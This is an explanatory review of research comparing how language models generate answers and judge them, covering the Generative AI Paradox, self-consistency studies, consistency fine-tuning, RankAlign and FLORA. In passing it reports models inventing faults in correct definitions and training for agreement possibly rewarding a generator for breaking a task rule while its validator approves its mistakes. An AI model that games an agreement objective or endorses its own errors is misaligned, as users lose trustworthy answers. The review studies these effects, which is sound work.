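The researchers read 200 explanations from each model and found that most of the models that rejected correct definitions had invented faults. In 62% of the sampled cases from GPT-5.2 with reasoning, however, the criticism of a correct definition was accurate but required more than the standard does. The wording of the question may also have encouraged rejection. The published prompt has a place for the definition but no separate place for the term, and a model that was not told which term it was judging would have had to guess.

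Claude Opus 4.6 had the opposite tendency. In 62% of the sampled cases where it accepted a faulty definition, its explanation showed some awareness of the fault, so its reasoning contained what it needed to reject the definition.

Sometimes a reasoning model supplied the missing part of a definition without remarking that it was missing. The standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inactive "until a failure occurs in a primary element". The faulty version ended at "occurs". GPT-5.2 accepted it, but explained that the spare starts up when the primary element fails. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same with a definition of demand paging, a way of managing computer memory. The faulty version left out where the pages of data go, but the model explained that they go into main memory.

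Ejaz and colleagues found 78 faulty definitions that both reasoning models accepted and at least one other model rejected. They use the redundancy case to explain how this can happen, but don't report how many of the 78 involved a restored phrase. Overall, GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted only 182 of the 4,618 faulty definitions.

Accepting the shortened definitions is also defensible. Saying that a spare starts "when a failure occurs" is less precise than the original, but most engineers would understand it, and the models were asked whether the definition was correct, not whether it was complete. More importantly, the models' judgements depended partly on prior knowledge of the concept and not only on the wording of the definition. That helps when a description is a little careless. It could cause errors when a researcher deliberately gives a familiar word an unusual meaning, for example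 by defining "complaint" to exclude complaints about price, because a model may sort the texts by the ordinary meaning instead.

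## Writing good answers and picking out good answers, compared with people

Mancoridis and colleagues tested only models. An earlier study, *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2024), compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with crowd workers on 13 sets of language tasks. The models' written answers usually scored higher than human ones, but the models were usually worse than the workers at picking the right answer from a list.

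### What the hypothesis claims

The researchers stated their hypothesis as a formula in the first version of the paper, *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023):

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Here t is a task, g is a score for generating answers to it, u is a score for understanding it, and ε is a margin large enough to matter. If a person and a model write equally good answers, the person should be clearly better than the model at understanding such answers.

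The formula does not compare a model's writing with its own understanding. Suppose a person and a model each write acceptable answers to 80% of questions. The model picks the right answer from a list of options 90% of the time, and the person does so 98% of the time. If the required margin is 5 points, the hypothesis holds because the person leads by 8, even though the model is better at picking answers than at writing them.

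Many readers take the paper to support the stronger claim that models generate better than they judge. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, cite it for the finding that models can be better at generating than at evaluating. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites it for cases where generation appears to outpace verification. West and colleagues encouraged this reading by also writing that models seem to acquire generation "more effectively than understanding".

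### Choosing the right answer

In the *selective* test, each task has two forms. In one, the model writes an answer, and three crowd workers vote on whether it is acceptable. In the other, the model picks from a list and scores only if it picks the dataset's reference answer. One item says that Austin had a rough day at work, went to a bar and had a drink, then asks the model why he did this. GPT-4 wrote that he probably wanted to relax and escape the stress of the day. But when it had to choose between "settle down", "go to the bar" and "order a drink", it chose "go to the bar" instead of the reference answer, "settle down".

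Five of the 13 datasets test common sense, three test dialogue, two test reading comprehension, two test the logical relation between statements, and one tests news summaries. Each model worked on 500 items per dataset. On 10 datasets, at least one of the two models was better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them. Both models showed this pattern on seven of those 10. These counts include differences of any size, whereas the formula requires a minimum margin.

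For two datasets, the researchers also varied how hard the wrong options were. In one of them, XSUM, the task is to summarise a news article. The easy wrong options were summaries of different articles. For the hard ones, the researchers replaced up to two names or similar details in the article with others that appeared in it, then had GPT-4 summarise the altered version. GPT-4 picked the right summary 100% of the time when the wrong options were easy and 19% of the time when they were hard. People were consistently accurate.

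If GPT-4 had been unable to tell the summaries apart, it would have scored at least 20% by guessing, since there were at most five options. It therefore seems to have preferred the wrong summaries. A person wrote the right option and GPT-4 wrote the hard wrong ones, so it may have favoured its own style over accuracy. Some of the hard options may also have been acceptable, since a changed detail makes a summary wrong only if the summary mentions it. There can't have been many acceptable ones, or people would have missed the reference answer more often too.

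West and colleagues also plotted scores for choosing against scores for writing. The slope was steeper for people than for GPT-4, and they concluded that the two abilities are more closely linked in people. But the plot has only 13 points and uses the hard options for XSUM, so the very low score of 19% could change GPT-4's slope considerably.

### Where the human scores come from

The human score for writing is the share of the datasets' existing reference answers that crowd workers accepted. No one wrote new answers for the comparison, and many of the references are options from multiple-choice tests. For the question about Austin, the reference answer was "settle down", while GPT-4 wrote a full explanation.

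Workers who compared GPT-4's answer directly with a human one often preferred GPT-4's, citing its length, style and extra information. When they preferred the human answer, it was often because it was brief. Most answers from both sources counted as correct, so the models' lead may come largely from fluency and completeness. It doesn't show that GPT-4 wrote better than a person trying to write a full answer.

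People's scores for choosing are probably inflated, because each human choice was the majority vote of three workers from a group of 130 who had passed a qualifying round. If one worker is right 90% of the time and the workers' mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 97% of the time. The models' answers were sampled at random, and the researchers don't describe any vote for them.

Choosing is also graded more strictly than writing. A model gets credit for writing any acceptable answer but has to choose the reference answer, so a defensible choice can be marked wrong. People face the same rule, but it may lower their scores less, because other people wrote the reference answers and probably had similar ideas about which answer was best.

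The hypothesis concerns a person who writes as well as the model, but the study tested no such person. It took its human writing from the datasets and its human choices from crowd workers. Where the models scored higher at writing, West and colleagues assumed that people who could write as well would be even better at choosing.

The study is still good evidence that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose answers less accurately than small panels of careful workers, especially when the wrong options were subtle. It is weak evidence that the models wrote better answers than people.

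The image experiments used separate models to make and recognise images, and the recognisers were worse than people at picking the image that matched a description. The best models have since overtaken young adults on at least one visual task, spotting AI-generated portraits, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026).

### Questions about the model's own text

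In the *interrogative* test, the model writes a passage, then answers questions about it with the passage still in its prompt. For XSUM, the model wrote an article from a one-sentence summary, then picked the best summary of its own article. For one dialogue task, it wrote a conversation leading up to a given line, then picked the line that should come next. The researchers used only passages that human raters had approved.

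GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 made frequent mistakes when answering questions about their own passages, and workers who read the same passages did consistently better. West and colleagues did not measure how well people answer questions about their own writing, but assumed that they would be nearly perfect. This assumption matters less than it might, because the workers beat the models without having written the passages.

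The comparison may still overrate people. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) described a similar gap in GPT-3, which could continue a passage sensibly but scored 47% and 58% on two versions of a reading test, while the best specialised model scored about 90% and 93%. It also notes that some people can hold a reasonable conversation about a topic while understanding almost none of it.

West and colleagues also wrote some questions by hand about GPT-4's stories and published some that it got wrong. In one story, three friends find treasure and hand it in. GPT-4 answered that a reader would expect them to tell the authorities, then named their decision to do so as the most surprising part of the story. Other mistakes are debatable. The researchers marked GPT-4 wrong for answering that one of the friends, Sara, had discouraged the treasure hunt, because the story doesn't say so explicitly,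 although it does say that she "constantly discouraged their dangerous adventures".

GPT-4 was often better at judging than at writing when the instructions were exact. In one experiment, it had to write text such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the last, and then say whether its text met the conditions. This result contradicts the stronger claim that models generate better than they judge, but it is compatible with the hypothesis because people would find such checks trivial.

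The researchers suggested several explanations but tested none of them. One was the way models are trained, and another was the amount of text they learn from. An average person would need more than 32 years to read Wikipedia alone, so a model may already have seen an answer that a person would have to work out. Models also learn from a huge number of authors, and may reproduce what is typical of a kind of text without keeping track of its details. Economic pressure may also contribute, since people find writing harder than understanding and developers therefore gain more by improving models' writing.

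### Later tests of generating and judging

Several later studies had no human comparison group, so they test the stronger claim that models are better at answering than at judging answers. In *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024), three models answered 905 trivia questions, then judged one another's answers and those of a weaker model, Vicuna-13b. GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly but judged only 80% of the answers correctly. GPT-3.5 scored 79% at answering and 62% at judging. PaLM-2 was slightly better at judging (70%) than at answering (66%).

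The table groups the verdicts by who wrote the answers the models were judging. The second column is also roughly the score a judge would get by approving every answer.

| Answers from | Answers that were right | GPT-3.5's verdicts that were right | GPT-4's verdicts that were right | PaLM-2's verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 78% | – | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | – | 88% | 79% |
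| PaLM-2 | 66% | 77% | 87% | – |
| Vicuna-13b | 46% | 33% | 64% | 52% |

When Vicuna's answers are excluded, GPT-4's verdicts were as accurate as its own answers, and much more accurate than approving every answer would have been. PaLM-2's high scores are less impressive, because approving everything would have done as well or better on the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Vicuna's answers were hard to judge because they sometimes listed several options or added invented questions. GPT-4 labelled one such answer "incorrect" and a similar one "I don't know". GPT-3.5 did worse than chance on Vicuna's answers, which suggests it applied a different standard from the human graders.

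Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, measured generating and judging on the same scale. A model wrote several answers to each question, then picked the best from a list of them. Its generating score was the score of an answer drawn at random from the list, and its judging score was the score of the answer it picked. In 54 of 56 experiments, the model's pick was not significantly better than the random one. For example, picking raised Llama-3-70B's score on school maths problems only from 77.7% to 78.8%.

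Equal scores in this design mean that a model can't tell its better answers from its worse ones, not that it judges as well as it generates. But picking also improves the score little when a model's answers to a question are usually all right or all wrong.

Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025), in *Explain-Query-Test*, made the interrogative test harder by hiding the model's text while it answered questions about that text. Five models, including GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1-preview, explained concepts from 14 subjects, wrote multiple-choice questions based on their explanations, and then answered the questions. They did worse than on an existing exam in the same subjects. Part of the drop may come from bad questions, because the models also wrote the answer keys, and a wrong key causes a right answer to be marked wrong.

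The models' answers also depended on the wording. The researchers asked each question in its original form and in three paraphrases. The consistency scores imply that GPT-4o gave more than one answer to as many as a fifth of the questions.

Models that write better answers also tend to be better at judging them. Liu and colleagues ranked 15 models by how often GPT-4o preferred their answers to those of an older model, and again by how closely their judgements matched GPT-4o's. The two rankings correlated at 0.84 on one set of requests and 0.97 on a more technical set. GPT-4o set the standard for both rankings, so a model with similar preferences would do well in each. The researchers also discarded more than half of the comparisons because GPT-4o's verdict changed with the order of the two answers.

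For tasks with more objective answers, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports similar correlations of 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for general knowledge and 0.90 for programming. These correlations are compatible with West and colleagues' hypothesis, because a model can judge better than weaker models but still worse than people.

### Stories by newer models

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared newer models with people at writing fiction. It used 100 stories that Reddit users had written from short prompts and another 100 written by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models. People and a judge model rated the stories for 11 qualities, on a scale up to 5, without knowing who had written them. The table shows the average ratings for four of the qualities.

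| Quality | People rating human stories | People rating AI stories | Model rating human stories | Model rating AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |

People rated the AI and human stories about equally. The AI stories had a statistically significant lead only for authenticity and elaboration (the amount of detail). The judge model rated the AI stories higher for all 11 qualities, and gave every AI story full marks for six of them. Its ratings of the human stories correlated little with people's ratings (0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise).

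The human stories make this a fairer comparison of writing than one based on multiple-choice options, although forum users rather than professional writers wrote them. The evidence about judging is more limited because Tutone and colleagues used a single open-source model as the judge, so the results don't show how well GPT-5.2 or Claude would judge stories. People also disagree about what is creative, which limits how closely any judge could match their ratings.

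Spotting contradictions in a plot is less a matter of taste. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) changed the later parts of published short stories to contradict a fact from the beginning, then asked models whether each story contained a contradiction. On stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, almost all the models scored close to chance. Giving the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini more time to reason did not help and sometimes made them worse. Newer models may do better.

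The models' own writing seems to have the same weakness. The best detector in the study flagged contradictions at least twice as often in models' modern retellings of classic stories as in the originals, and over 50% more often in their summaries of stories. The detector makes mistakes, so these figures are rough. Raters who enjoy a fluent story may not notice that its plot contradicts itself. If so, their ratings overstate how well models write, and some of the apparent gap between writing and judging comes from checking the writing less strictly than the judging.

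## Checking one's own answers, and training for agreement

Comparing a model with itself avoids the need for a fair human standard. Li and colleagues measured how often models contradict their own answers. Their study opens with an example in which ChatGPT correctly answers that 7 + 8 is 15, then says that answer is wrong. They then trained one model to agree with itself, which raised its consistency from about 60% to over 90%. Its answers also improved overall, but on one task they improved at first and then got worse while its consistency kept rising.

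### Six tasks

The table shows how often each model was consistent. Li and colleagues mixed right answers with wrong ones, or shuffled the order of two options, so a validator that ignores the content scores 50%. Alpaca-30B is an open model with 30 billion parameters.

| Task | What the generator does | What the validator decides | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Gives a right and a wrong answer to an addition or subtraction | Whether an answer is correct | 67.7% | 75.6% | 53.9% |
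| Plan arithmetic | Changes one number in a sum so that it does or doesn't reach a new total | Whether the new equation is true | 66.0% | 62.0% | 50.2% |
| Harmful questions | Replies in a harmless or a harmful way | Whether the reply is harmful | – | – | 51.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | Writes as a given persona, even when the task conflicts with that persona's beliefs | Which of two personas is more likely to have written the text | 79.6% | 52.0% | 49.0% |
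| Trivia | Gives a right and a misleading answer | Which of the two is right | 89.6% | 95.3% | 79.9% |
| Style | Rewrites a text, for example to make it more humorous | Whether the original or the rewrite has more of that style | 92.6% | 94.3% | 74.6% |
| Average | | | 79.1% | 75.8% | 59.9% |

The averages for the GPT models leave out harmful questions, because those models gave the same stock reply to all of them. This hardly affects the comparison, since Alpaca averages 61.5% on the remaining five tasks. Correcting for chance matters more, changing GPT-4's average to 0.52 and Alpaca's to 0.20.

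The low scores don't always mean the validator is bad. In one sample problem for plan arithmetic, the model has to change one number in 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 so that the total becomes 52. Changing the 4 to 1 would work, but the sample answer changes the 19 to 7, which gives 61. The validator correctly marks the new equation false. If the model was meant to reach 52, the test counts this as inconsistent, although only the generator made a mistake.

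The same can happen with conflicting instructions. In another sample, the generator has to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment in the persona of a gun control supporter. It writes that the right to bear arms is critical, and the validator attributes the text to a supporter of the amendment. That answer fits the text, because the generator abandoned its persona. GPT-4's score of 52% on this task may therefore reflect poor role-playing by the generator more than poor judgement by the validator.

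### Training on the pairs that agree

Li and colleagues' method, *consistency fine-tuning*, needs no correct answers. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a large set of questions as the generator.
2. The same model judges those answers as the validator.
3. A program keeps the cases in which the two agree and discards the rest.
4. Further training makes the model more likely to give both the answers and the verdicts in the cases that are left.

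The improved model then produces a new set of answers and verdicts, and the steps repeat. Each round starts again from the original model and trains it on the newest set.

The researchers ran three rounds on Alpaca-30B. The table's last two columns are simple averages over the six tasks, calculated from the published results. The generator's score combines accuracy on three tasks with GPT-4's ratings on the other three.

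| | Consistency | Generator's score | Validator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.1% | 64% | 80% |
| After round 1 | 85.9% | 76% | 87% |
| After round 2 | 93.0% | 77% | 88% |
| After round 3 | 94.1% | 74% | 88% |

The study's main claim is an increase from 60% to 93%. The starting figure used here, 65.1%, is the fairer baseline because it includes step-by-step working on the two arithmetic tasks, which the trained model also used.

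The improvement carried over to new writing styles. After training on 40 styles, such as "satirical" and "poetic", the model was consistent on 87% of rewrites in styles it had not been trained on, compared with 66% before. Training on all the pairs, without filtering out those that disagreed, left average consistency at 63.4%, so the improvement depended on the filtering.

The filter helps because answers that pass it are more likely to be right. Suppose that a generator is right 70% of the time and its validator correctly judges 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. The validator then approves a right answer in 56% of all cases and a wrong one in 6%, so about 90% of the approved answers are right. Li and colleagues saw a smaller effect on trivia, where the answers that passed the filter scored 10 points higher than those that failed.

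The calculation changes if the validator shares the generator's mistakes. If it approves every wrong answer but still only 80% of the right ones, about 65% of the approved answers are right, which is worse than not filtering. The model then trains on its own errors and on verdicts that they are correct.

### Rising agreement, falling accuracy

Agreement can rise while accuracy falls, as happened on the plan arithmetic task. Between the first and third rounds of training, consistency rose from 82.4% to 97.0%, while the generator's accuracy fell from 63.1% to 47.5%. Accuracy before training was 44.1%, so the later rounds erased most of the first round's gain.

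These figures are hard to reconcile with the validator's accuracy, which was 96% after the third round. Suppose half of the requests are for a wrong answer and the model nearly always supplies one. A validator with 96% accuracy will agree on about 96% of those. On the other half, it should approve most of the right answers and reject most of the wrong ones, so agreement should be about 48%. Overall consistency should then be about 72%, not 97%. The same calculation for the untrained model gives 71%, almost exactly the measured figure.

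One possible explanation is that the validator learned to approve this generator's particular mistakes, and that the researchers measured its accuracy on other examples. Another is that the generator learned to change more than one number. The validator decides only whether the new equation is true, so it would correctly approve a true equation that broke the rule about changing a single number. Training for agreement would then reward the generator for breaking that rule. The published results don't show which of these happened.

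Li and colleagues also found weaker gains in a smaller model, Alpaca-7B. Its consistency on the style task rose from 61% to 82%, but the quality of its rewrites fell slightly, from 61% to 60%. They suggest that a weak model's consistent answers contain too many errors to be useful for training.

A developer who has correct answers can train the validator to be right instead of merely to agree. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. They rewarded one version for solving the problems and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. Each batch of solutions to judge contained equal numbers of right and wrong ones.

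| Model | Problems solved, trained to solve | Problems solved, trained to judge | Solutions judged correctly, before training | Judged correctly, trained to solve | Judged correctly, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

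Practice at judging improved the models' solutions about as much as practice at solving did. The models were tested on judging solutions written by another model, so their judging scores reflect more than familiarity with their own style. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to judge solutions. That fits the two smaller models, but the largest one gained 4.4 points at judging from learning to solve, nearly as much as the 5.0 it gained from learning to judge.

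### Consistent mistakes in newer models

Newer models also agree with themselves when they are wrong. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 12 kinds of test in which a model produces something and then judges it. In one, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to answer the new question.

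On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when judging their own examples of a concept and 0.67 when judging their own non-examples. Scores on non-examples varied widely between models. Mistral Large scored −0.44, so it contradicted itself on about 72% of its non-examples, although this is based on a small number of cases. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that a tendency to approve things may affect some scores.

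They then compared each model's consistency with how often it repeated a set of medical mistakes that models had made and doctors had confirmed. More consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. They estimated that the odds of repeating a mistake would be about 1.4 times as high for a model with a consistency of 0.8 as for one with a consistency of 0.5.

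This is weak evidence that consistency causes mistakes. The pattern appears only in comparisons between models, and there were only ten. Any single model was no more likely to repeat mistakes about the concepts on which it was most consistent. The pattern also depends heavily on one of the 12 tests, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning, then judges it, and scores as consistent if it accepts the reasoning. The confirmed mistakes include advice that leaves out warnings or follow-up steps, so both measures may partly reflect the same tendency to produce or accept incomplete answers.

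Agreement is still a useful sign of accuracy. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from finance exams and company accounts. They then altered each question in up to ten ways, such as by rephrasing it, reordering the options or translating it. This method measures agreement across versions of a question, not between generator and validator.

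Highly consistent answers were right 94% of the time, and the others 66%. But the models were so consistent overall that 60% of their wrong answers were highly consistent too. Discarding the less consistent answers cut the error rate only from 8.7% to 5.8%. Asking a second model would not have caught all the remaining errors, because the two models were consistently wrong on many of the same items.

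Agreement among a model's answers is weaker evidence that they are correct when the questions are harder. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a study by Ding that used graduate-level science questions. When more than 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the model was still wrong 48% of the time. The figure is approximate because students had run the model separately and nobody had recorded which version they used.

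### Agreement over every possible answer

Li and colleagues' measure covers only answers the model writes. A validator often has to judge answers from other sources, including ones the model would rarely give. RankAlign, a 2025 method by Rodriguez and colleagues, therefore compares the generator and validator roles over a set of candidate answers, both right and wrong.

Each candidate answer gets two scores. The generator's score is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that the model begins its reply with the first token of that answer. The validator's score is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". The correlation between the two scores measures consistency. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

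When the candidates include both right and wrong answers, the correlation can be high just because both roles score every right answer above every wrong one, even if they disagree about the order within each group. The researchers therefore also calculated the correlation for right and wrong answers separately. When Gemma-2-2B named the category a thing belongs to, the correlation was 0.76 overall, but 0.55 among right answers and 0.45 among wrong ones. For trivia questions, it was 0.19 among right answers.

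RankAlign trains the validator to rank answers in the same order as the generator. For each pair of answers, it minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log P(yes to the first) − log P(yes to the second)])

where the first answer is the one the generator considers more likely. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly differences count. The loss is small when the validator is also more inclined to say yes to the first answer.

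The two answers in a training pair can come from different questions. Gemma-2-2B assigned a very high probability to "fruit" for olives and a lower one to "mammal" for a poodle. Training on that pair would make the model more likely to agree that olives are fruit, which is an improvement, but also less likely to agree that a poodle is a mammal.

Across four tasks and three small models, the correlation rose by 0.32 on average. On the category task, it reached 0.94 for Gemma-2-2B, with little loss of accuracy. The results on trivia were much worse:

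| Trivia results | Correlation before | Correlation after | Right answers the validator accepts, before | Right answers it accepts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.19 | 0.57 | 63.7% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.13 | 0.70 | 100% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.19 | 0.65 | 64.3% | 0% |

The last model became far more consistent by this measure while rejecting every right answer. This can happen because the training depends only on the order of the scores. If all the validator's scores fall by the same amount, their order and the correlation don't change. A user could lower the threshold for counting a score as a yes, but these trivia questions included no wrong answers, so the results don't show whether the validator would still separate right answers from wrong ones.

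The training can also damage the generator, because both roles use the same network. On a scale where 100 means the right answer is always the generator's first choice, Gemma-2-2B's trivia score fell from 52.8 to 9.6. A variant that measures each change relative to the original model avoided most of this damage, scoring 45.4, and also raised the correlation to 0.68.

Rodriguez and colleagues also tried a version of consistency fine-tuning. On a synonym-replacement task, it raised Gemma-2-2B's approval of its own answers from 41.5% to 93.4%, while the correlation fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55. They conclude that a model's approval of its own answers gives only a limited view of its consistency. The comparison is a little unfair to Li and colleagues, because it counts only how often the validator outputs yes and omits the random choice they had added to catch indiscriminate approval.

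### Correcting for how common an answer is

The poodle example shows a problem with RankAlign's target, because an answer can be correct even if the generator rarely produces it. Synonyms cause the same problem. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing, but a good generator will produce the first far more often.

In 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues addressed this with a method called FLORA (Frequency-corrected Learning of Ordered Rank Alignment). It compares how likely the model is to give an answer when the goal is a correct answer with how likely it is to give the same answer when the goal is a wrong one. A common word is fairly likely in both cases, so the comparison removes much of the effect of word frequency.

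The method rests on a model of an ideal agent. The agent is unsure which answers are right, so it assigns a probability to each possible list of right answers. To answer a question, it picks a list according to those probabilities, then picks an answer from that list. If someone requests a wrong answer, it picks one that is not on the list. For any particular answer, let

- pV be the probability that the answer is right, which is the total probability of all the lists that include it
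- pG be the probability that the agent gives the answer when it has to give a right one
- pG′ be the probability that the agent gives the answer when it has to give a wrong one
- a be the average chance that the agent picks the answer for a right reply, if it is on the list
- b be the average chance that the agent picks the answer for a wrong reply, if it is not on the list

To give the answer as a right one, the agent must have a list that includes it and then pick it. To give it as a wrong one, the agent must have a list that leaves it out and then pick it. So

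pG = pV × a

pG′ = (1 − pV) × b

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives

pV / (1 − pV) = (pG / pG′) × r, where r = b / a

The left side is the validator's odds that the answer is right. If r is 1, those odds are pG divided by pG′. The derivation requires pV to be strictly between 0 and 1, so the agent can never be certain.

The table applies this to the question "What's an example of a noble gas?", with invented probabilities and r = 1. Hydrogen is not a noble gas.

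| | Helium | Oganesson | Hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability when trying to be right (pG) | 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Probability when trying to be wrong (pG′) | 0.03 | 0.0003 | 0.20 |
| Odds of being right (pG / pG′) | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Probability of being right (pV) | 91% | 91% | 9% |

The agent offers helium 100 times as often as oganesson, but it is equally confident in both. Ranking the answers by pG alone would put hydrogen above oganesson, and dividing pG by pG′ corrects the order.

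The equation holds for any value of r, because r accounts for any difference between how the agent chooses right answers and how it chooses wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues assume that r is close to 1, and their conclusion depends on this, but they can't measure r. There is some reason to doubt the assumption, because there are far more things that aren't noble gases than things that are, so each wrong answer should get a smaller share of the probability.

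That alone would do little harm, since FLORA only ranks answers to the same question. If r were 0.1 for every answer, all the odds would shrink tenfold and the order would stay the same. But the ranking can be wrong if r varies between answers. If r were 1 for helium and 0.1 for oganesson, the same probabilities would make helium 91% likely to be right and oganesson only 50%.

Unlike the ideal agent, real language models also lack a single set of beliefs behind both roles, and they have had much less training in giving wrong answers on request than right ones. The researchers therefore tried two versions of the correction. One follows the equation and asks the model for a wrong answer. The other divides by the probability of the text with no question before it, which measures how common the text is and takes less computation.

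### What FLORA changed

The three tests covered following detailed instructions, writing short Python programs and naming members of a category. For each question, the researchers collected right and wrong answers, many of them written by other models. They measured how often a model gave a right answer a higher generator score than a wrong one. Random ranking would do this 50% of the time.

The correction helped even before any training. When the request was for an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets, the untrained Gemma-2-9B ranked a right email above a wrong one only 43% of the time, partly because it gave high probability to short, generic emails that broke the rule. The correction, which adjusts for how common each text is, raised this to 85%, so some of the apparent inconsistency came from the measure. On the programming task, though, the version of the correction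 that needs less computation improved the ranking but lowered the correlation with the validator from 0.34 to 0.22.

FLORA then trains the generator to follow the validator's ranking, the reverse of RankAlign, because the validator was more accurate on these tasks. It also trains both roles on answers that carry correct labels, whereas consistency fine-tuning relies on agreement alone. It drops labelled pairs in which the validator's ranking conflicts with the labels.

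The table shows how often each model ranked a right answer above a wrong one. The measurements in every column include a frequency correction, even for models trained without one.

| Task and model | Untrained | Trained on labels only | RankAlign | FLORA, text with no question | FLORA, request for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma-2-9B | 78.2% | 74.4% | 74.9% | 85.1% | 60.8% |
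| Instructions, Qwen-3.5-9B | 69.3% | 73.1% | 75.4% | 79.6% | 66.0% |
| Programs, Gemma-4-31B | 72.9% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| Programs, Qwen-3.5-9B | 65.7% | 94.1% | 90.2% | 83.2% | 88.9% |
| Categories, Gemma-2-9B | 81.2% | 88.1% | 91.6% | 92.5% | 92.3% |
| Categories, Qwen-3.5-9B | 73.5% | 82.6% | 88.2% | 87.3% | 88.2% |

The better version of FLORA came first or tied for first in five of the six rows. Correlation rose most clearly for Gemma, from 0.36 to 0.63 on instructions and from 0.22 to 0.76 on programs, where the best earlier method reached 0.49. On categories, RankAlign's correlations were slightly higher than FLORA's.

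The version that follows the equation did best on programs with Gemma, but on instructions it left both models worse at ranking than before training. This may be partly because the researchers scored every method on that task with the other correction. A developer would still need some labelled answers to choose between the two versions.

Some of the gain came from frequency correction during training. Without it, Gemma's ranking score fell from 94.2% to 87.9% on programs and from 85.1% to 78.5% on instructions, but only from 92.5% to 90.9% on categories. The validator's accuracy stayed about the same or improved, except on categories, where it dropped by one to three points.

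The results on programs may be too favourable. To make correct but unusual answers, the researchers wrote the variable names in all the correct programs in capital letters. A model could therefore learn to prefer capitals without learning anything about whether a program works. This would help explain why training on labels alone raised Qwen's score from 65.7% to 94.1%, higher than either version of FLORA.

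All of these scores come from ranking existing answers. Rodriguez and colleagues did not test whether the trained models wrote better emails or programs.

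## Cases where judging is more reliable than generating

FLORA trained the generator to follow the validator because the validator was more accurate, and studies of simple facts often report the same advantage. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre taught models invented facts and found that they could verify a fact before they could generate it. Judging is more reliable than generating under some conditions, but in several studies, correcting for guessing removes much of the measured gap.

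### Learning an invented fact

Nobody outside a company knows how often a given fact appeared in its model's training data, so the researchers invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained eight open models on them. They used two models from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion. The training text contained statements but no questions.

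After each pass through the sentences, the researchers asked the model for the cure, which tests generation. They also asked whether a proposed cure was right, which tests verification. Half of these questions asked whether the answer was correct and half whether it was incorrect, so a model that always replied "True" gained nothing. The scores are

generation = share of questions answered correctly

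verification = (1 − α) × share of right answers accepted + α × share of wrong answers rejected

where α is the chance that the person asking proposes a wrong answer. The study mostly sets α to 0.5, so a model that accepts everything scores 50%. With α at 0.1, the same model would score 90%. The paper therefore also reports the verification score minus the score of the best constant reply. This puts guessing at zero, but when α is 0.5 a perfect validator gets only 0.5, compared with 1 for a perfect generator.

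In all eight models, verification improved before generation. At some points a model verified facts well above chance but could generate almost none of them. The gap closed faster in larger models and never closed in the smallest Phi-4 model. It was not visible in the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text and could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed.

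The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off. Verification levelled off at a higher point in larger models and in those trained longer on the invented facts.

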